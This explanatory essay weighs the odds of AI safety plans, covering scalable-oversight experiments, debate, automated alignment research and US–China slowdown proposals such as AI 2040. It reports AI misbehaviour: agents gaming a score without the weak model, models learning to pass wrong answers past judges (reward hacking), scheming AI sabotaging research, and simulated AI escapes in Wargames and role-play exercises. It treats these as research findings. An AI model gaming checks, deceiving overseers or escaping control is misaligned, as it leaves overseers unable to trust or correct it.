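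When OpenAI announced its plan to build an automated alignment researcher, it wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" but was optimistic. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, went further, telling Wiblin in an interview that the plan was "pretty likely" to work. One of his reasons was that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Neither the announcement nor this remark gave a numerical probability of success.

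The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to the promised share, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. One said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year.

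This is weak evidence about whether scalable oversight can work, because OpenAI hardly tried the plan it had announced. It is better evidence about how to estimate a plan's chances. Suppose Leike thought the plan had a 70% chance with the promised resources and a 10% chance without them, and that the chance of getting them was 40%. The plan's overall chance was then 34%, and an outsider who heard only "pretty likely" would have overestimated it by a factor of two. (These figures are invented.)

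### Ratings for overseers and the models they oversee

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate a chance of success. They pointed out that regulators of other dangerous technologies use numbers, such as a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core, while most guarantees for scalable oversight had been qualitative.

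They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable model that tries to defeat it, and used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_model − R_overseer) / 400))

Here R stands for a player's rating. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if rated 200 points lower and 9% if rated 400 points lower.

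Each AI model in the study had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues had the models play against each other and used the results to give each model two more ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the model under oversight. They then fitted a curve for how each game rating depends on general ability.

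The curve has up to three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and its game rating stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until the model has nothing more to learn, then goes flat again, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. Engels and colleagues first checked this shape on a simple counting game, where it fitted well, though some weaker models deviated from it. They used a simpler curve for oversight games where the data did not justify all three parts.

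The most important quantities are the slopes of the two lines, which show how much overseers and the models they oversee each gain from general ability. As both improve, oversight gets easier if the overseers gain more and harder if they gain less.

### Four games and their success rates

Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. With that gap, Chatbot Arena voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

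| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability does | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Improves judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, in a group discussion, which player is secretly an opponent | Improves both, and overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains hidden malicious behaviour | Improves both, and overseers less | 10.0% |
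| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a simulated story | Improves overseers but not the escaping AI | 9.4% |

Backdoor Code looks the most worrying for the future, because attackers gain more from general ability than reviewers do. This advantage came from more capable models writing working code more often. Their working backdoors were about as easy to spot as those from weaker models. The advantage might shrink once every model can write working code, or grow if models learn to hide their backdoors.

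### How many steps to take

The success rates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the model people want to use. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

An invented game shows how the number of steps affects this product. Each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's game rating in either role, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. The strongest model is 800 general points above the first overseer. If n equal steps cover that gap, the opponent's game rating minus the overseer's is 800/n − 400 at every step.

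| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance of success for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Adding steps makes each contest easier, but the overseer in this game loses one time in eleven even against an opponent of equal ability, so a long chain gives it too many chances to lose. The best chain here has four steps and fails two times out of three.

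Nested oversight helps in this example because the game favours the overseer. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable opponent, one step would succeed 1.0% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best in that case, as long as both sides gain equally from general ability.

In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one step is best at larger gaps because reviewers eventually lose their advantage. The rates in the earlier table already use the best number of steps for each game, and they generally fall further as the gap grows beyond 400 points.

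### What the rates mean for real systems

Debate's 51.7% success rate is only slightly above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. In the other three games, random play almost never wins, so even a 10% success rate takes some skill.

None of the four rates estimates how often a company would keep control of a real AI system. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, and such models may be poor substitutes for one that acquired hostile aims in training. In Wargames, a third model acting as narrator decided whether the AI had escaped, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The calculation for several steps is an extrapolation, because Engels and colleagues tested only single contests and assumed that the fitted lines continue. If the same blind spot affected every overseer in a chain,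 the steps would succeed or fail together, and multiplying their success rates would give the wrong result.

The number of attempts also matters, and it can help either the overseer or the model. Suppose an overseer has an independent 10% chance of catching each act of sabotage. Over thirty acts, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one, and one catch might be enough for the company to shut the model down. But if the first act could cause a catastrophe, the relevant figure is the 10% chance of catching that act.

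Companies would also have to repeat the oversight process for each new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues call the probability of losing control the "Compton constant" and show how even a small risk adds up. If each round had a 99% chance of success, the chance of still being in control would fall to about half after 69 rounds.

The comparison between games is probably more useful than the success rates. It suggests that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer has the advantage at equal ability and gains more from becoming smarter. To estimate P(X) for scalable oversight, one would still have to judge how much real supervision resembles Debate and how much it resembles Backdoor Code.

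### People who trust the model too much

The overseers in Engels and colleagues' games were AI models. *Confirmation bias* instead tested people's own weaknesses, in two studies where participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people used GPT-4 to help them answer two-choice questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. The model alone got 75% of these questions right. Half of the participants began by reading its arguments for both answers, a simple version of debate. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong, and so did a group given the model's guidance on checking them.

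*Confirmation bias* also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. On factual questions, those who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. The teams may have done better partly because people used a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its overseer can.

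Accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. A person who accepts every answer from a model that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but will catch none of the model's errors, including any deliberate deception that oversight was needed to catch.

### Debate in 2026

More recent experiments give some support to debate with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either answer, did not help.

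The improvement is modest. Judges chose between two statements, so people who lost confidence in their mistaken beliefs and started guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A weighted vote among several people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Neither figure is nearly high enough for deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe.

Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical AI judges discuss their verdicts, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true of panels that combined different models. This is a reason for caution about long chains of AI overseers, especially if they are all versions of one model.

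In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on a judge.

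Neither of these experiments trained the debaters. Training is a harder test, because a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports such a test on mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged a stronger one's solutions, and the researchers knew the right answers but did not use them as rewards. Without debate, the stronger model soon learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

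Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore achieved 45% of the possible improvement, although that was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues thought it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had started to fall and would not know when to stop training.

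The researchers also had to limit critics to 150 words. Without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even when the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge unless developers impose some restriction of this kind. The limit also keeps critics from explaining complicated errors, which would matter more for safety research than for school-competition mathematics.

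### Handing the problem to AI researchers

OpenAI's team for building an automated alignment researcher no longer exists, but Anthropic has pursued the idea. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the oversight problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in seven days by tuning existing methods. The Claude agents closed 97% of it in another five days, for about $18,000.

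Their methods did not always carry over. The best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding, and the second best made coding worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, but the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents found ways to score well without using the weak model at all, and the researchers caught and disqualified these cases.

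The agents worked so quickly because a computer could score each idea. In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and sycophancy. These benchmarks also produce a score, but a model that scores well on a deception benchmark may still deceive people in other situations.

This difference is central to *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Ordinary science is harder to judge than work that aims to improve a single number, but experiments and mathematical proofs eventually expose many mistakes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Alignment includes a lot of ordinary science and some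 conceptual research. Carlsmith hopes developers can automate the scientific part first, then use it to test and improve ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

He argues for aiming at an AI that matches top human alignment researchers before attempting superintelligence. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence without help, they could presumably also build this less powerful system, so little is lost by starting there. He describes three main ways to fail:

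- **Evaluation:** people cannot tell good research from bad. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how AI assistance could let ordinary crowd workers judge new work in string theory, for example.
- **Scheming:** the AI secretly pursues its own aims, and sabotages its research or withholds its best ideas. Developers would have to prevent this, detect it, or get useful work out of the AI anyway, which Carlsmith considers quite scary.
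- **Resources:** developers do not provide enough time, data, computing power or staff. He says he has no clever answer to this problem, which is much like the one that Superalignment's members described.

Carlsmith thinks humanity has "a real shot" but could plausibly fail on any of these fronts. He does not give odds. Even having a trustworthy AI do the research would not guarantee success, because research at that level might not be enough, however much of it is done, or developers might not give the AI enough time before they build something more dangerous.

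Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no AI schemes. They imagine each generation of AI helping to show that the next is safe, much as in nested oversight. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. People and AI systems could then agree that a dangerous model is safe. Nobody would know that oversight had failed, whereas the researchers in Engels and colleagues' games know when an overseer has lost.

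The problem is worse when many pieces of evidence share a weakness. Suppose developers start with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming and run ten experiments. An honest model always passes each one, and a scheming model passes half the time. If the model passes all ten and the experiments are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and a scheming model would pass every experiment if the assumption were false. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine evidence like this. In debate, for instance, the judge can check each claim in an argument without learning how much the evidence for different claims depends on the same assumption.

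### From one game to the AI transition

An oversight experiment usually measures how often a judge reaches the right verdict on one kind of question. Here X means that some method reliably supervises the systems that matter by the time they exist. Even if a judge decided 95% of debates correctly, P(X) and P(S | X) could both be far from 95%.

One reason is that a judge's verdicts affect what a model does only through training or deployment decisions. A model trained on accurate verdicts could do good work under supervision and still behave differently without it. This risk belongs mostly in P(S | X) if X covers only supervision during training, and mostly in P(X) if X also covers everything the model does in use.

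Companies also have to use the method. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues think the volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't, development of that piece would stop until they can. Such audits could be useful even if debate never works, but they can cover only a sample of the work.

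Success might also depend on every developer. If five companies build superintelligence and each has an independent 90% chance of supervising it reliably, the chance that all five do is 59%. Whether one failure would be catastrophic depends on what the other four systems could do about it, which an experiment with one judge and two debaters can't test.

A lost game also does not imply a catastrophe, because the model in the game is trying to defeat its overseer, while a real model might have no such aim, or other safeguards might stop it. Overseers' losses in most rounds of Wargames therefore do not show that P(S | not X) is zero. It would be close to zero only if powerful models usually became hostile without reliable supervision and nothing else could contain them.

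Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate as an oversight method and is one of Bowkis's co-authors, still thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview with him for 80,000 Hours, he sees no compelling evidence that the plans will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman, and he thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Researchers can't yet test whether oversight works on superhuman AI, because they need to know the right answer to score the judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on questions that experts can already answer, and giving AI systems research problems whose solutions were published after the systems' training data ends.

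## International slowdown plans: chances of adoption, survival and success

If developers cannot test their oversight methods on superhuman AI before they build it, governments could at least give them more time. That would probably take an international agreement, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. Such an agreement can fail in more ways than a research programme can. Governments may never sign it, they may sign it and later abandon it, or AI may cause a catastrophe while everyone is still complying.

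MIRI's draft agreement would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. MIRI accepts that governments won't adopt it tomorrow, and offers it as an end goal that they could reach in stages. It also admits that the agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It thinks the agreement is worth pursuing anyway because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. A Narrow Path, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also starts from the need to prevent superintelligence, but for 20 years.

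MIRI's argument gives governments a reason to sign an international agreement, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to sign or how long they would comply. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a slowdown called Plan A, and its authors have estimated the chances that governments would adopt it and keep to it. They call the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction" and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

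### The deal in Plan A

*AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which the US president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, when AI is about to automate its own research, and China accepts. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* presents this as believable because China shares many American worries about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

In the story, the deal doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. Very few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the governments can control the supply of new ones. They also trace the existing chips, nearly all of which are in large data centres, and send inspectors to each other's sites. All new training stops until monitoring equipment is ready, which takes about six months. Companies then resume training, but they must publish almost all their research so that rivals and outside scientists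 can spot dangerous methods. Each country regulates its own companies. By 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and progress stops again while huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, about ten years later than it would have without the deal.

### The authors' odds

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared Plan A with the alternatives. The table gives his median estimates of how each plan would turn out, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. The plan letters do not match those in Greenblatt's 2025 scheme, although Greenblatt is a co-author.

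| Plan | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages Chinese AI and spends its lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation slows US companies | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down on its own | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

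Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely of the plans listed.

Lifland estimates that Plan A has a 72% chance of avoiding AI takeover and a 42% chance of leading to a great future. In the remaining 30% of futures, people avoid takeover but still miss a great future, which could happen if, for example, a president or company head uses obedient AI to become a dictator. A reader who counts that as a catastrophe would put Plan A's chance of success below 72%.

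Other reports give different figures. The summary of 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*), puts the chance of adoption at 5–20% and the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman cites the authors' estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

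The two ranges for adoption are fairly easy to reconcile. The 5–20% covers Plan A "or something like it", which is broader and therefore more likely. The authors may also have become more hopeful. Kokotajlo recorded the interview in late July, around the time more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. In early August he discussed with Lawfare why he had already changed his estimate of the chance of adoption, and called the letter "really encouraging".

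### Does the 15% include a collapse?

The figures for catastrophe are harder to reconcile. Lifland's 72% implies a 28% risk of AI takeover under Plan A, and the authors' individual estimates run from 19% to 30%. Total catastrophe should be at least as likely as takeover, which is one form of it, but Kokotajlo's 15% is lower than all of these. (Greenblatt (2025) had gone lower still, with 7% for his own Plan A.)

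One explanation is that the 15% applies only if the deal holds. Suppose it fails 48% of the time, and each failure returns the world to the race in Plan D, with its 75% risk of takeover. Failed deals alone would then contribute 36 percentage points of risk, more than twice the 15%. They would exceed Lifland's 28% too. If the 15% covers only deals that hold, the overall risk under Plan A is about 44%:

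0.52 × 0.15 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.44

This may be too pessimistic, because a seriously impaired deal could still slow the race, and a deal that collapsed in its ninth year would have left nine years for alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the first few years, and he ranks a breakdown second. That ranking is consistent with a 48% chance of collapse or impairment only if many of those cases would not end in disaster.

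Here X could mean either "governments sign Plan A" or "governments keep to Plan A until 2040". On these figures, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 56% if governments sign the plan and 85% if they keep to it until 2040.

### What another point of adoption is worth

The following example is illustrative. Suppose the chance of success is 85% with the plan and 40% without it. Each extra percentage point of adoption then adds

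0.01 × (0.85 − 0.40) = 0.0045

or 0.45 percentage points, to the overall chance of success. The 85% already has to allow for the possibility that the deal collapses, or the gain will be too high.

If the chance of adoption is 10%, the overall chance of success is 44.5%, and 36 of those percentage points come from futures without the plan. Work that raised the chance of success in those futures from 40% to 41% would add 0.9 points overall, as much as raising the chance of adoption by two points. So even people who think a deal is by far the best outcome have good reason to want others to prepare for not getting one.

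The gain also depends on what the deal would replace. By Lifland's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from an all-out race to Plan A lowers the risk of takeover by 0.47 points, but moving it from strong domestic regulation in the US to Plan A lowers the risk by only 0.27. Moving a point from a race to domestic regulation lowers it by 0.20, so a campaign that could make regulation rather than a race three points more likely would reduce the risk more than one that could make Plan A one point more likely.

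### How long would a deal last?

Arms control offers a few precedents. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades before Russia and the US fell out over Ukraine. New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. These cases are too few and too different from AI to give a useful base rate, but they are a reason not to assume that a deal will survive.

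*AI 2040* also describes a complete halt to frontier AI, called Plan S, which is closer to MIRI's proposal. In a forum discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The group recommends Plan A mainly because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with little alignment research done on advanced systems by then. Kokotajlo said he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

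If a deal has a 48% chance of failing within ten years, and the yearly risk is constant, that risk is 6.3% a year. The deal would then have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years and a 14% chance of lasting thirty. The real rate would probably change over time. It might fall as governments got used to cooperating, but better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to train and easier to hide. A halt might be more durable than Plan A because its rules are simpler. But a pause of several decades would need a much lower yearly failure rate than *AI 2040* estimates for its own plan. At 1% a year, a deal would have a 74% chance of lasting thirty years.

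The authors have also tested their ideas in about 100 role-playing exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Most began with countries and companies racing. About ten began with the US and China having already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo said these went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Alignment research made little progress, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

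These games are useful for finding ways a deal could go wrong. They are weak evidence about how often it would, since the players decide how leaders behave and whether the AI turns out to be aligned. They also provide no evidence about the chance of adoption, because the organisers assumed at the start that the deal had been adopted.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that a deal that fails could leave the world worse off than no deal. He imagines a city that stops a fire at its gates, then puts up huge buildings of dry wood to help people study it. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster.

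The deal in Plan A holds back improvements in software from about 2030, when AI is close to automating its own research, but lets companies keep building data centres. The world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than it would have in 2030, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

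Companies would also publish every new algorithm, including those regulators considered too dangerous to use, so anyone who broke the deal could use the banned ones at once. Many more companies and countries would have enough computing power to do this.

These dangers could make the deal itself less stable. If a government could reach superintelligence within a week of cheating, each would have a reason to cheat first. How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. If the race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race can't be much worse. But Davidson also considers a world where limited computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%. In that world, a failed Plan A could cause a disaster that would otherwise have been avoided.

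Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories but let software improve slowly. The main drawback is that companies would rely more on new software, and less on larger models, to increase capability. Smaller models may have to reason in a form that people can't read, whereas a very large model can reason in readable text. Secret projects could also obtain software advances more easily than data centres. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but thinks governments should start by allowing only software progress because that is easier to reverse. Building more data centres later would take a while, but persuading countries to demolish existing ones would be much harder.

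### Mutually assured compute destruction

*AI 2040* already anticipates this problem. Under its plan, the US builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada, within easy reach of the US. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending them an encrypted message. If either side breaks the deal, both lose the computing power they have added since the deal began. *AI 2040* calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

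If the arrangement works, a breakdown of the deal would return the world roughly to where it was before, but with more known about alignment. Kokotajlo therefore thinks a failed deal would be "at least not worse" than never having made one. He admits it would be messy, and finds it very plausible that governments would fail to agree on who could destroy what.

Davidson doubts that governments could detect cheating and destroy the data centres quickly enough. A delay of a few days might let the cheat finish, or copy its AI somewhere safe. The cheat might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance. With more than two powers, a country might have to rely on a rival to act. If China were the one able to destroy Europe's data centres, the US could not stop the two from cheating together.

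His greatest worry is that governments would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation. The same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own in return. The exchange might even worsen China's position. In the scenario for 2040, China has about half as much computing power as the US, but both would keep older chips in storage at roughly their pre-deal levels. If both countries' data centres were destroyed, China would have about a tenth as much computing power as the US.

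Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because the cheat could quickly rebuild if its chip factories and robots survived. The other side would have to destroy most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that the chip maker Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destruction on this scale. He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. That would remove the risk of hesitation but make a false alarm much more dangerous. Friedman already worries that valuable and deliberately exposed data centres would tempt governments to strike first in a crisis.

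### When a failed deal is worse than none

Because of dry tinder, the case where governments try the plan and fail needs its own probability. The chance of success if governments sign is

P(S | sign) = P(deal holds) × P(S | holds) + P(deal fails) × P(S | fails)

In the earlier example, success was 40% likely without a deal and 85% likely with one. Suppose the 85% applies only to deals that hold, and 52% of them do. If a failed deal is no worse than no deal, as Kokotajlo thinks, the chance of success after signing is 63%, and each extra percentage point in the chance of adoption adds 0.23 points to the overall chance of success. If a failed deal leaves only a 20% chance of success, the chance after signing is 54%, and each extra point adds 0.14 points, less than a third of the original 0.45.

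Signing raises the chance of success only if

P(deal holds) > [P(S | no deal) − P(S | fails)] / [P(S | holds) − P(S | fails)]

The next table applies this to three people, all with invented estimates.

| | Pessimist | Moderate | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without a deal | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of success if a deal holds | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Chance of success if a deal fails | 0% | 20% | 60% |
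| How likely the deal must be to hold | 12% | 31% | 86% |

With a 52% chance that the deal holds, the pessimist and the moderate should want governments to sign, but the optimist should not. The optimist agrees that a lasting deal would be safest, but rates it only 5 points better than no deal, and rates a failed deal 30 points worse than no deal.

The dispute about mutually assured compute destruction therefore matters in practice. If experts became convinced that it would work, the third row would rise towards the first, and signing would be worthwhile even if the deal probably wouldn't last. If they became convinced it wouldn't, governments could still limit the damage by allowing fewer new data centres.

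### Would both governments accept the terms?

The authors estimate that the technical cost of verification is small. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developing and making the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A crash programme to produce the equipment would take six to eighteen months. Governments could start before it was ready by sending inspectors to check by hand that the chips were off, but those chips could not then be used to serve customers. These figures exclude the much larger cost of delaying AI's benefits.

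Friedman thinks it is unrealistic for countries to go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, as they do in the scenario. He writes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist and core work is behind schedule or has not started.

His main objection would apply even if the monitoring equipment worked perfectly. Monitoring can detect violations, but it can't give a country a reason to accept the rules. The US and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should lead, who should get access to research and who should inspect military sites. Plan A appeals to China because it shares algorithms and lets Chinese companies catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If the deal preserved the American lead, China would probably see it as a way to hold China back.

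Changing the terms of a slowdown plan to make China more likely to accept can make the US less likely to, and vice versa. Suppose one draft has a 60% chance of acceptance in China and 10% in the US, and a draft more favorable to the US reverses these. If the two decisions are independent, each draft has a 6% chance of being accepted by both. A compromise that each side is 35% likely to accept has a 12% chance, but one that each is only 15% likely to accept has about a 2% chance. Friedman fears that no terms would satisfy both countries.

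Kokotajlo replies that sharing algorithms gives away little, because security at AI companies is so poor that China is probably getting them anyway. The US would also keep its lead in computing power throughout. Davidson worries more about what happens if the deal collapses and nobody destroys the data centres. China would then be much better placed to win the race than it is today, and he thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a global dictator. He still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises this one.

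China could also sign the agreement and cheat by running a secret project. The authors calculate that such a project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and conclude that it would not be worth trying. But a small chance of winning deters a government only if it would lose something by trying, and a reader argued in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that China could gain even if its secret project never succeeded, because the agreement would slow the US.

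Some people would start with much less. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the AI dialogue that followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations like those for arms control. Friedman favours crisis hotlines, limited inspections and other narrow agreements that could grow over time. These proposals are much more likely to be adopted than Plan A, but they would do less to slow a race. Their value for preventing takeover depends largely on whether they make a stronger deal more likely later.

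### Events since July 2026

In *AI 2040*, the deal with China comes before any serious regulation in the US. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first, because China would take a proposal more seriously from a country that had already made some of the sacrifices. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which build on American progress.

The political climate has become somewhat more favourable to a slowdown. Kokotajlo says that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the employees' letter. According to Hamamoto, Amodei published an essay in September calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. Later that month, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would significantly slow the race. These events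 probably make domestic regulation more likely, but they are weaker evidence for an international deal because none of them commits China to anything.

Meanwhile the time available has shrunk. *AI 2040* assumes that AI will be able to automate its own research in 2030, the year after the deal. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, and everyone who wrote that update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow it down. If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come about two years after the development it was meant to prevent. A crash programme for monitoring equipment begun in December 2026 would finish between June 2027 and June 2028.

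Faster progress could also make governments more willing to act. Kokotajlo has found that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. In his team's exercises, leaders who had let the race continue often worked together to shut AI down after a frightening incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, but by then it was usually too late.

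## How well people forecast whether research and policy will succeed

An estimate such as the AI Futures Project's 3–15% for the adoption of Plan A is useful only if the people making it have some skill at forecasting. Critics who think such numbers mislead doubt that anyone has this skill. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI transitions, but funders, doctors and professional forecasters have put probabilities on other projects and events and later checked them against the outcomes.

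### Funders who scored their own predictions

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, encourages its staff to make predictions about the grants they recommend. One staff member gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due and 743 had been scored as true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) found that staff were fairly well calibrated except at the highest probabilities. Only slightly more than half of the events they thought at least 90% likely happened, though there were just eight of these.

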